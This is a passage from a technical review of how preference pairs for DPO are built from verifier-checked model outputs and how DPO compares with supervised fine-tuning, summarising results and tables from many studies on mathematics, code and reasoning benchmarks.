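Most of the surviving prompts are of medium difficulty for the model. In a dataset with equal numbers of problems at the four solve rates in the table, problems at 0.5 make up a quarter of the prompts but 55% of those that survive with eight samples. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one would give these problems an even larger share of the data, since four correct and four incorrect responses make 16 pairs, while one correct and seven incorrect make only seven. The cap on pairs per prompt limits this effect. The balance matters because every pair starts DPO training with the same weight.

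Losing the easiest prompts reduces accuracy only slightly, since the model already solves them. The hardest prompts are a greater loss because they are where the model has the most to learn.

The supply of pairs also shrinks as the model improves. Pang and colleagues repeated their procedure after each round of training. On ARC-Challenge, a test of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model gave too few wrong answers. The number fell in the third round even though they raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely and so produces more errors.

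Taking more samples per prompt helps with both the easiest and the hardest prompts, but with diminishing returns. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared different numbers of samples for a 7-billion-parameter model, using a version of DPO for multi-turn solutions. Going from 6 to 12 samples per prompt raised accuracy from 82.0% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 49.2% to 51.2% on MATH. Going from 12 to 30 added 0.4 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH.

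Adding the reference solution makes hard prompts usable without extra sampling, and Pang and colleagues did this for GSM8K. But it requires a worked solution, and ARC-Challenge supplies only the right letter, so they had to drop the questions that the model never answered correctly.

Prompts that the model always solves can still be used to teach it to skip unnecessary reasoning. *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026) samples 16 database queries with written reasoning and 16 without. If all 16 without reasoning are correct, the direct answer becomes the chosen response. This saves computation but is not meant to improve accuracy.

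### Where the two responses come from

Sampling both responses from the model is the most common choice in these recipes, but there are several alternatives.

| Response | Source | What the pair can teach | Cue that can give the label away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Reference solution | Methods the model does not yet use | The dataset's writing style |
| Chosen | The model's own correct sample | To do reliably what it already does sometimes | Length, if wrong attempts run longer |
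| Chosen | A stronger model's correct sample | Better methods and clearer working | The stronger model's wording and layout |
| Rejected | Another label | Which label is right | A label that is rarely correct in the data |
| Rejected | The model's own error | To avoid mistakes it really makes | Missing or badly formatted answers |
| Rejected | A corrupted correct solution | To avoid one kind of mistake | Traces of the corruption |

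The cues matter because DPO rewards any change that widens the margin. If chosen solutions are usually short, the model can widen it by writing less, without getting better at mathematics. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure a cue by how often someone who saw nothing else could pick out the chosen response. If the cue appears in a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of chosen responses and a share *p*<sub>r</sub> of rejected ones, and the two responses are independent, that accuracy is

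$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If 90% of chosen solutions put the final answer in a box and only 30% of rejected ones do, a model can pick out the chosen response 80% of the time from the box alone. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not reduce this figure.

Curci and colleagues derived the formula for pairs built without a verifier, in which one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. Such pairs lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks by 0.14 points, while pairs from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, raised it by 4.80. The judge may explain part of the difference, but adding more generators without a judge also recovered some of the lost performance for most of the models they tested.

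Sampling both responses from the same model removes the differences between two authors, but the model's wrong attempts can still differ from its right ones in length or format. The same formula applies, with *p*<sub>c</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub> measured on the model's correct and incorrect samples. Before training, developers can compute it for length, layout and similar features, and match the pairs on any feature that predicts the label too well.

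The prompt can also contain a shortcut, which comparing the two responses will not reveal. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 CommonsenseQA questions. The chosen response was the right letter and the rejected response was a random wrong letter, so every label was correct. Each prompt also contained an annotation that always marked the right answer. On 300 test questions whose annotation marked a wrong answer, the model gave that answer the highest score 81% of the time with β = 0.05 and 62% with β = 0.1.

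### How good the chosen response should be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the quality of the chosen or the rejected response matters more. They started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 and collected five responses for each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. A reward model, not an answer checker, sorted the five into best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other fixed. The chat score below is a length-adjusted win rate judged by a language model. Each result is an average of three runs.

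| Chosen and rejected response | Chat score (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen response raised the chat score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by at most 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen response dominates. On GSM8K, however, the scores span 1.8 points whichever response is varied. At 80% accuracy on 1,319 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the GSM8K results do not show which response matters more.

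In a further test, they kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the difference in reward between chosen and rejected responses. Cutting the average difference from 3.54 to 1.92 barely changed GSM8K accuracy, which went from 81.2% to 81.3%. The experiment therefore gives no reason to search for especially bad rejected responses for mathematics. It also doesn't show whether a better-written correct solution helps more than a merely correct one, because its quality scores didn't measure correctness and clarity of reasoning separately.

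### Own samples in programming

Miao and colleagues tested pairs from a verifier more directly. They collected problems and unit tests from programming websites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, and sampled eight programs per problem from each of three code models with about 7 billion parameters. Programs that passed all their tests could be used as chosen responses, and those that failed as rejected responses. They compared DPO on these pairs with rejection fine-tuning on the chosen programs alone. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval+, which has 164 Python problems and many more tests per problem than the original HumanEval.

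| Model | Before (%) | Rejection fine-tuning (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 77.4 | 73.8 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 70.7 | 70.1 | 73.2 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | 32.3 | 30.5 | 34.8 |

DPO improved all three models on all four benchmarks in the study. Rejection fine-tuning raised only one of the twelve scores and lowered nine, although Miao and colleagues describe it as an improvement. Both methods used the same chosen programs, so the rejected ones may have been useful. The individual gains are small in absolute terms, and the largest in the table is nine problems out of 164.

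Miao and colleagues also trained each of two models on the other's pairs. CodeQwen still improved, to 79.9%, but gained less than from its own pairs. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 70.7% to 69.5%, a difference of only two problems, although the programs it trained on came from a model with higher scores. Both programs in each pair changed at once, so the results don't show whether unfamiliar correct programs or unfamiliar mistakes caused the drop.

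Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected responses, sampling some of them from the model being trained. Using such responses in 10% of the pairs raised GSM8K accuracy from 80.8% to 82.2%. When the chosen responses were of lower quality, the same change raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.0%. These differences are also close to the sampling error, but they fit the idea that a model improves more from training on its own mistakes than on mistakes from other sources.

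### Which mistake to reject

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the worst of many wrong responses does not make the best contrast. They took 200 responses per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained each model 21 times, once on each possible pairing of the seven.

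For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the best response with the worst gave a chat score of 43.1%. Replacing the worst with the response two standard deviations below the mean raised the score to 48.1%. Training loss was lowest when the worst response was the rejected one, which suggests that the two responses in those pairs were too easy to tell apart. Pairs with very similar scores also did badly. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response was one standard deviation above it, the chat score was 34.6%.

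The exact position of the rejected response seems to matter less than avoiding the extremes. In a run with 400 samples, pairing the best response with one at the mean gave a score of 48.2%, compared with 49.1% when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean and 42.0% when it was the very worst. Xiao and colleagues' practical rule is to reject the worst of five random samples, which is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean if scores are normally distributed.

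They did not test the 21 combinations on mathematics. With their final recipe, GSM8K accuracy was 76.9% when they chose the best of five samples, 77.3% when they chose the best of 200, and lower for the sample counts in between. A verifier that returns only right or wrong also cannot rank mistakes in this way. The nearest equivalent is to prefer a complete solution with one error to gibberish, and filters for length and format already do part of that.

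Corrupting a correct answer gives more control over the mistake. Yang, Li and Wang (2026) did this in *DiARC* for the ARC-AGI puzzles (unrelated to ARC-Challenge), in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The correct grid was the chosen response. To make the rejected one, they shifted the correct grid, altered its shapes or added noise, and for some puzzles they changed the program that generates the answer. A corrupted grid can always be made, so every puzzle yields a pair whatever the model's solve rate.

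Across three models and six sets of puzzles, DPO raised accuracy by an average of 2.48 points over the starting SFT models, using the best corruption for each combination of model and puzzle set. On the five sets where all four types of grid corruption were possible, each type alone gained between 1.7 and 2.0 points on average. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because there was no continued SFT run for comparison. Judging by the steps between its scores, the set with the largest gains has only 46 puzzles.

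Yang and colleagues suggest that corruption works when it resembles the model's own errors. In one puzzle, the starting model left some regions unfilled, and one of their corruptions removes small filled regions. They also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the rules of individual puzzles and noticed that it kept making the same few types of edit. All three models did worse with 200 edited puzzles than with 100, which they attribute to this repetition. The drop was at most one percentage point, or about four of the 400 test puzzles, so it is weak evidence that repetitive edits hurt performance, though the risk is plausible.

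### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier harms rejection fine-tuning when it passes a wrong response, but when it fails a correct one, that response is just left out of the training data. In DPO, the correct response can become the rejected one in a pair, which trains the model to disfavour it.

The damage from verifier errors depends on the solve rate. Suppose a verifier misjudges 5% of right responses and 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, 5% of the accepted responses are wrong and 5% of the rejected responses are right. At a solve rate of 0.1, the verifier accepts 9.5 right responses for every 4.5 wrong ones, so 32% of the possible chosen responses are wrong. At a solve rate of 0.9, 32% of the possible rejected responses are right. The tilt towards medium difficulty therefore reduces labelling errors, while taking more samples to get pairs from very easy or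 very hard prompts adds more of them.

Weak unit tests are a common source of false passes. Miao and colleagues report results on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, which has the same problems but extends the tests. Before DPO, CodeQwen's programs passed the original tests on 136 problems and the extended tests on 127, so about 7% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. For the weaker CodeLlama, the figures were 64 and 53, so about 17% were wrong.

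*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "false positives" for right answers reached by faulty reasoning and argues that they limit methods in which a model trains on its own output. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) measured them on 32 questions on which all of a baseline model's correct answers had come from faulty reasoning. On these questions, GPT-5 had 4 false positives among 29 correct answers and o4-mini had 12 among 25. The rates on ordinary questions are presumably lower, since the selection favoured problems that invite this kind of error.

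Multiple choice makes lucky answers much more common. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so with eight samples the filter keeps the question with probability 0.90. The resulting pairs contrast lucky guesses with unlucky ones and contain no information about which reasoning is better. In mathematics, a model that cannot solve a problem rarely guesses the answer, so the filter usually removes the prompt.

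Pang and colleagues raised this concern about ARC-Challenge but still improved accuracy from 77.8% to 86.7%, possibly because the starting accuracy was high. If the model knew 70% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score about 78%, and only a tenth of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. At a starting accuracy of 40%, half would be lucky guesses by the same reasoning. Yes-or-no verdicts are worse, because a guess is right half the time. *Q-Reflector* uses such verdicts to select its pairs and warns that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

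Whether errors average out depends on how regular they are. Pan and colleagues show that if chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π<sub>w</sub> and π<sub>l</sub>, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the reference model writes all the responses, and let *a*(*y*) be the probability that the verifier accepts response *y*. The ratio in the formula is then proportional to the odds of acceptance, *a*/(1 − *a*). If a right solution passes 95% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, their odds are 19 and 1/9. The right solution's probability relative to the wrong one's grows by a factor of 171 with β = 1, and by more with a smaller β. With enough data, DPO thus still shifts probability towards right solutions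 despite random verifier errors. However, it cannot distinguish a wrong solution that always passes from a right one.

### Building pairs from a noisy claim checker

*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents VERI-DPO, a method that uses a checker far less reliable than a test suite. The task is to summarise a patient's hospital stay. The checker is a language model that compares each claim in a summary with the medical records and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed. Even its stricter contradiction warnings are right only 29% of the time, though that is well above the 8% of claims that are contradicted overall.

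Instead of trusting single labels, the method compares whole summaries. It samples eight for each prompt and gives each a score that rises with supported claims and falls with contradicted claims and repetition. A pair must meet four conditions:

- The scores differ by at least 2.
- The numbers of claims differ by no more than six, so that a summary cannot win merely by saying less.
- The chosen summary has at most two claims labelled contradicted, and at most one strict warning.
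- The rejected summary has at least one strict warning.

The 2,160 training prompts yielded 1,513 pairs. On average, the checker labelled 0.5 claims as contradicted in the chosen summary and 4.8 in the rejected one, a difference unlikely to come from random errors alone.

After DPO on these pairs, the share of contradicted claims in summaries for 20 test patients fell from 10.7% to 1.9% as measured by the same checker, and from 11.6% to 6.4% as measured by GPT-4o, which was not used to build the pairs. Part of the larger drop may therefore come from the model learning what the checker accepts. SFT on the chosen summaries reached only 10.0% as measured by GPT-4o. On 1,000 patients from a later dataset, DPO brought a much smaller improvement by the GPT-4o measure, from 11.2% to 10.2%.

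Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the method and trained each version three times. With randomly chosen and randomly ordered pairs, GPT-4o labelled 10.2% of claims as contradicted, compared with 7.4% for the full method. Without the controls on claim numbers and repetition, the figure was 8.6% and the summaries contained five times as much repetition. Dropping the conditions on warnings and contradicted claims made no clear difference (7.1%), so most of the improvement came from comparing whole summaries.

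Correct labels may also matter less than the procedure assumes. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs from one model's responses to 3,500 mathematics problems, covering all four combinations of right and wrong for the preferred and rejected responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on each set. Its average mathematics score was about 71.1% before DPO. Pairs that favoured a right answer over a wrong one gave the best result, 73.0%, and pairs of two wrong answers gave the worst, 71.9%. Even pairs that favoured the wrong answer over the right one produced a gain. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. The gain from reversed pairs could also come from effects of DPO training that do not depend on which response is better.

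## How much DPO adds to supervised fine-tuning

In five studies published between December 2025 and October 2026, DPO scored from five points below SFT to nine points above it on tasks with checkable answers. Some of that spread comes from differences between models and tasks. Much of the rest comes from how the researchers set up the comparison, especially the data they used for SFT.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

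Researchers can compare DPO with SFT in two ways. They can train the same starting model with each method separately and compare the results, which treats DPO as a replacement for SFT. Or they can apply DPO to a model that has already been through SFT and test whether it improves further. Developers usually have to decide whether to add DPO after SFT, so the second comparison is closer to their situation. The two comparisons can give different answers because SFT may already have taught the model some of what DPO teaches, such as the expected answer format.

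Measuring a model before and after its DPO stage does not separate the effect of DPO from the effect of additional training. The control is continued SFT, in which the same checkpoint gets more supervised training instead of DPO. Suppose a model scores 70% after SFT, 74% after DPO and 73% after continued SFT. The score rises four points after DPO, but three of those points would have come from more supervised training.

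Training the control for more passes over the original SFT data tests whether the first stage stopped too early. Training it on the chosen responses from the preference pairs is a narrower test. The control and the DPO run then train on the same good solutions, so any difference between them must come from the rejected responses and the loss that uses them.

How the researcher measures "more training" also matters. For every pair, DPO runs two responses through the model being trained and two through the reference model. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, one DPO pair takes about as much as eight forward passes, and one SFT response takes as much as three. An SFT run with the same computation can therefore train on about 2.7 responses for every DPO pair of similar length, but a run with the same number of examples trains on only one.

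The SFT and DPO runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts and chosen responses, or differences in the data may explain the result. Both methods need a comparable search for good settings, because DPO usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT and also has β to tune. Each result needs several runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the data. The verifier must parse both models' answers equally well so that the score reflects problem-solving rather than formatting.

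### DPO in place of SFT

The widest swing in results comes from Li (2026), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K, using the same code, optimiser, batch size and learning rate for every method. SFT and DPO both started from the released instruction-tuned model, so DPO replaced SFT instead of following it. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

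| Model size | Before | SFT | DPO | DPO minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.56 | 33.97 | 33.97 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.16 | 54.36 | 49.08 | −5.28 |
| 3 billion | 10.69 | 18.35 | 14.44 | −3.91 |
| 7 billion | 75.82 | 76.42 | 83.85 | +7.43 |

Li attributes the reversal at 7 billion parameters to scale. Li used LoRA for the largest models and full fine-tuning for the others, but the choice of method made little difference when Li tried both at 3 billion parameters.

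The runs also differed in their training data, with SFT using GSM8K's reference solutions and DPO using pairs that the model had generated itself. Training on reference solutions can lower the accuracy of a model that already solves most of the problems in its own way. Xie and colleagues measured this on Qwen3-4B, which solved 92.5% of GSM8K before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions cut its accuracy to 83.1%, while using its own correct solutions instead raised it to 94.6%.

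The same thing may have happened in Li's experiment. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 31%, so the reference solutions were better than most of what it wrote, and SFT beat DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 76% and gained almost nothing from training on them. If that is the explanation, the reversal comes from the SFT targets, and rejection fine-tuning might have matched DPO at 7 billion parameters, but Li did not run that comparison.

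Answer format also explains part of the result. The scores above come from strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the expected layout. Li also scored the models with flexible matching, which looks for a number anywhere in the response. The 3-billion-parameter rows below come from earlier single runs, so they differ slightly from the first table.

| Model | Strict matching (%) | Flexible matching (%) |
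|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, before training | 10.69 | 62.93 |
| 3 billion, SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 |
| 3 billion, DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 |
| 7 billion, SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| 7 billion, DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |

At 3 billion parameters, both methods raise the model's score under strict matching but lower it by about 19 or 20 points under flexible matching. At 7 billion, DPO's lead shrinks from 7.4 points under strict matching to 4.7 under flexible matching, so more than a third of the lead came from the layout of the answers. Flexible matching can also be inaccurate, because it can pick up a number that wasn't meant as the answer.

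Li discovered that the training code had ignored the random seed when ordering the data, so runs with different seeds had been copies of one another. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter runs three times. SFT scored between 53.9% and 55.2% and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%, which makes SFT's lead at that size fairly secure. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%, but SFT had only one run with the corrected code. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, so the evidence for the reversal is one distinct run per method. The 7.4-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but it is unknown how much a new seed would change it.

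The methods scored almost the same on MATH. Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, trained with SFT, DPO, two other preference methods and a form of reinforcement learning, on 5,000 MATH problems. Scores ranged from 26.50% for DPO to 27.04% for SFT. The 0.54-point spread is smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 0.63 points. Li interprets this as evidence that the choice of method matters less on harder problems. But all five models were trained on GSM8K, not on MATH, so the result concerns transfer and does not show how SFT and DPO would compare after training on competition problems.

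Xie and colleagues came closer to giving SFT and DPO equal data. In their seven-task comparison, both runs started from the same model and used the same prompts and chosen responses. Average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.0% with SFT and to 81.3% with DPO. On GSM8K, where both runs trained on the model's own correct solutions, SFT reached 94.6% and DPO 93.8%, a difference of 11 questions.

Only the prompts and chosen responses were the same for both methods, although the paper describes the training data as identical. For GSM8K and for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the rejected response in every pair was an empty string. Such pairs teach the model to avoid empty responses, which it hardly ever gave, and contain no information about mistakes in arithmetic. The DPO run also processed 16 pairs per step, against 32 examples for SFT, over the same 1,600 steps, so it saw half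 as many chosen responses. SFT's small lead on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence about how DPO would perform with real errors as rejected responses.

### A DPO stage with the same chosen responses

The Olmo 3 models provide a case of DPO after a thorough SFT stage. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues report these scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | Change |
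|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | +5.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 67.8 | 75.1 | +7.3 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | −2.0 |

The AIME gain is about one and a half more questions right out of 30. Because the model attempted each question 32 times, the gain is unlikely to come from luck in sampling the answers, though it could differ on another year's questions. On MATH, the error rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, or about a third more errors. One DPO stage thus raised scores on the two tests where the SFT model still had much room to improve, but lowered its already high score on MATH.

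Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses in the preference pairs and Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones, with no verifier labelling either. As a control, Ettinger and colleagues continued supervised fine-tuning from the SFT checkpoint on the chosen responses alone, which lowered its scores. DPO used the same starting checkpoint, prompts and chosen responses, so its benefit must have come from contrasting the two responses rather than from more exposure to Qwen3 32B's solutions.

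The advantage also lasted into the next stage, where RLVR that started from the DPO model ended higher than RLVR that started from the SFT model. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that preference tuning extends what the model can solve beyond what SFT achieves and prepares it for reinforcement learning. If RLVR had produced the same gain when started from the SFT model, a separate DPO stage would not be justified.

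Miao and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, using pairs from unit tests. DPO improved models that rejection fine-tuning mostly made worse. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) provides a third instance, in mathematics. It compared DPO with what it calls rejection fine-tuning, meaning SFT on the better responses only.

They ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they sampled responses from 16 different models, ranked them with a reward model and trained two Olmo SFT checkpoints offline on the result. This kind used neither a verifier nor the trained model's own samples, so it isn't rejection fine-tuning in the usual sense. In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base online on its own fresh responses, sorted by whether the final answer was correct. The table includes AMC, an easier contest that qualifies students for AIME. All figures are percentages.

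| Model and labels | Test | Before | SFT on better responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, reward model | AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 15.8 | 25.2 |
| | AIME 2025 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 25.2 |
| | AMC 2023 | 42.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reward model | AIME 2024 | 14.2 | 27.1 | 32.1 |
| | AIME 2025 | 8.1 | 27.5 | 25.6 |
| | AMC 2023 | 52.3 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, answer checker | AIME 2024 | – | 16.2 | 18.1 |
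| | AIME 2025 | – | 12.9 | 18.1 |
| | AMC 2023 | – | 61.7 | 61.1 |

DPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning is large for Olmo 3 7B and inconsistent for the other two models. Over six mathematics benchmarks, it averages 6.1 points for Olmo 3 7B and 2.6 points for each of the others. With the answer checker, the case of most interest here, the lead is one of the smaller ones.

The comparison is unfair to DPO in one respect, because DPO used one random pair from each group of responses while the SFT run trained on all the better responses. Leng and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that averages the loss over every pair in a group. This version trains on the same better responses as the SFT run and includes the SFT loss on them, so it adds only the contrast with the worse responses. It beat SFT by 11.8 points on average for Olmo 3 7B, 9.4 for Olmo 3.1 32B and 3.5 for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the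 answer-checked data, it gained 3.2 points on AIME 2024, 6.9 on AIME 2025 and 5.0 on AMC.

Extra pairs can help because picking a single pair at random adds noise to each update. Leng and colleagues show that averaging over all pairs leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can only reduce its variance. For Olmo 3 7B, eight responses per group gave most of the benefit, and 16 added little.

Leng and colleagues tuned DPO more than SFT, which favoured DPO. For Olmo 3 7B, they tried four values of β, and the average mathematics score after single-pair DPO was 46.5% at β = 2, 44.5% at 5, 40.5% at 10 and 38.8% at 15. SFT on the better responses scored 40.4% at the one learning rate they used for every method, so the two methods would have appeared tied if they had tried only β = 10. (These values are much larger than the usual 0.1 because they divide each log-probability by the length of the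 response.) They also picked checkpoints by their mathematics scores during training, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate more.

### DPO with a likelihood term

The DPO runs in the last table include some SFT, because Leng and colleagues added a likelihood term with a weight of 1 to the DPO loss, as Pang and colleagues had done before them. They tested the term by setting its weight to 0. The next table gives average mathematics scores for single-pair DPO, with β = 2 for the two offline models at the end of training and β = 5 for the online model at its best checkpoint.

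| Model | Before (%) | DPO, weight 0 (%) | DPO, weight 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, offline | 19.5 | 10.8 | 21.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, offline | 32.0 | 42.8 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, online | – | 43.5 | 45.7 |

Leng and colleagues prepared an SFT model from Google's Gemma 3 4B base model, and pure DPO nearly halved its accuracy. With the likelihood term, accuracy rose by two points instead. In the online experiment, pure DPO led SFT by only 0.4 points, so most of the 2.6-point lead depended on the added SFT loss. The versions that use whole groups were even less stable. Without the likelihood term, Olmo 3 7B trained with one of these versions scored 38.2% after 200 steps and zero by the end of training.

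The sweep tested only two weights, so it shows that some likelihood term is better than none but not how much is best. Li's results also suggest that including one helps. Among 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, each run five times, the highest average on GSM8K was 53.9% for ORPO, which builds a preference loss into SFT. Standard DPO averaged 49.8%. The difference was not significant after Li corrected for the number of comparisons, partly because the DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Many of the differences reported in this literature are no larger than that, so single-run comparisons call for caution.

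### Continued SFT with equal computation

None of the experiments described so far gave the SFT run the same computation as DPO. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for one model size. Its models answer questions with the help of Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. To show that a conclusion follows from premises, the model writes the premises and the negation of the conclusion as constraints. If Z3 determines that they cannot all hold, the conclusion follows. The model can run Z3 several times and repair its constraints before it answers.

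A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, produced the training data, usually in three attempts per problem. Ganguly and colleagues sorted these attempts into three groups. Gold attempts reached the right answer and used Z3 on constraints that expressed the problem. Silver attempts also reached the right answer but had weak constraints, so a verifier that checked only final answers could not have distinguished them from gold. The rest failed in some way. SFT trained on the 10,785 gold attempts. DPO then paired gold attempts with silver or failed ones, with β = 0.1 and one-sixth of the SFT learning rate.

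Each model made four attempts at each of 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. The first three columns of figures below show the accuracy of a single attempt, and the last three show the share of problems on which all four attempts were correct.

| Model | Before (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | All four: before (%) | All four: SFT (%) | All four: DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 64.1 | 89.2 | 91.7 |
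| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.8 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 85.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 98.6 |

SFT supplied 10.4 of the 11.4 points that the smallest model gained. SFT slightly lowered the largest model's accuracy, and DPO then raised it above its starting level. On questions about spatial relations, for instance, the largest model's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.5% after SFT and rose to 97.4% after DPO.

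DPO barely changed which problems the models could solve at least once in four attempts. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models had 7,213 solved problems in common. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone another 8. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 200 comparisons, so the difference is probably real, but it is only 17 problems, or 0.2% of the total. At 9 billion parameters, the DPO model alone solved 13 problems and the SFT model alone solved 8. At the largest size, the counts were 7 and 0.

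The gains in reliability are larger in large part because requiring four correct attempts in a row magnifies any change in accuracy. If every problem were equally hard, raising accuracy from 96% to 97% would raise the chance of four correct attempts from 84.9% to 88.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by less than this, from 89.2% to 91.7%. Ganguly and colleagues also averaged the differences by dataset over the benchmarks that the SFT and DPO runs shared. The gains at this size were then smaller, at 0.5 points for single attempts and 0.8 for all four.

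DPO had a larger effect on how the models reached their answers. An attempt counts as verified-correct if the answer is right and Z3 returned a verdict on constraints that were neither trivial nor unrelated to the question. DPO raised the rate of verified-correct attempts by 5.0, 3.6 and 4.6 points over SFT for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. The preference pairs trained for this directly, since the rejected responses included silver attempts with right answers. After DPO, the 4-billion-parameter model also used 7% fewer tokens per attempt than after SFT, and the largest model used 14% fewer.

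It is less certain whether the constraints became more faithful to the questions. The automatic check counts how many words from the question appear in the model's program, including its comments. With comments removed, the share of the question's words that appeared was 0.7 percentage points higher after DPO than after SFT at 4 billion parameters, the same at 9 billion and 0.3 points lower at 27 billion.

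Ganguly and colleagues ran a control comparison on five harder benchmarks that the models had not trained on, each with 200 problems, mostly on logic and spatial relations. They replaced the DPO stage of the 4-billion-parameter model with more SFT that used the same amount of computation. They also tried a version of DPO that treated gold, silver and failed attempts as three separate levels of preference.

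| Training | Single attempt (%) | At least one of four (%) | All four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| Continued SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |
| DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |
| DPO with three levels | 58.6 | 69.9 | 41.9 |

Continued SFT achieved the same gain in reliability as DPO and a third of its gain in accuracy. This is somewhat surprising, because the SFT loss had already levelled off when the DPO stage began. DPO still led by 1.2 points on single attempts and by 1.8 on solving a problem at least once, but with 1,000 problems and no repeated training runs, neither lead is certain. Changing only the treatment of silver attempts in the pairs lowered DPO's score by 1.7 points, more than its 1.2-point lead over continued SFT.

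So more SFT might have produced the same reliability gains on the 37 benchmarks. Ganguly and colleagues did not run the control at the two larger sizes. It would have been useful at 27 billion parameters, where the first round of SFT had already lowered accuracy and more might have done further harm.

### What happens to confidence

A model that is as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones is harder to supervise, and accuracy alone does not measure this. On all seven of their tasks, as on BoolQ, Xie and colleagues found a lower calibration error after SFT than after DPO. For classification, they measured confidence as the probability of the label the model picked. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

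The table averages results over the seven tasks, counting TriviaQA with and without supporting documents as two. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence is useless for finding errors.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
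| Before | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

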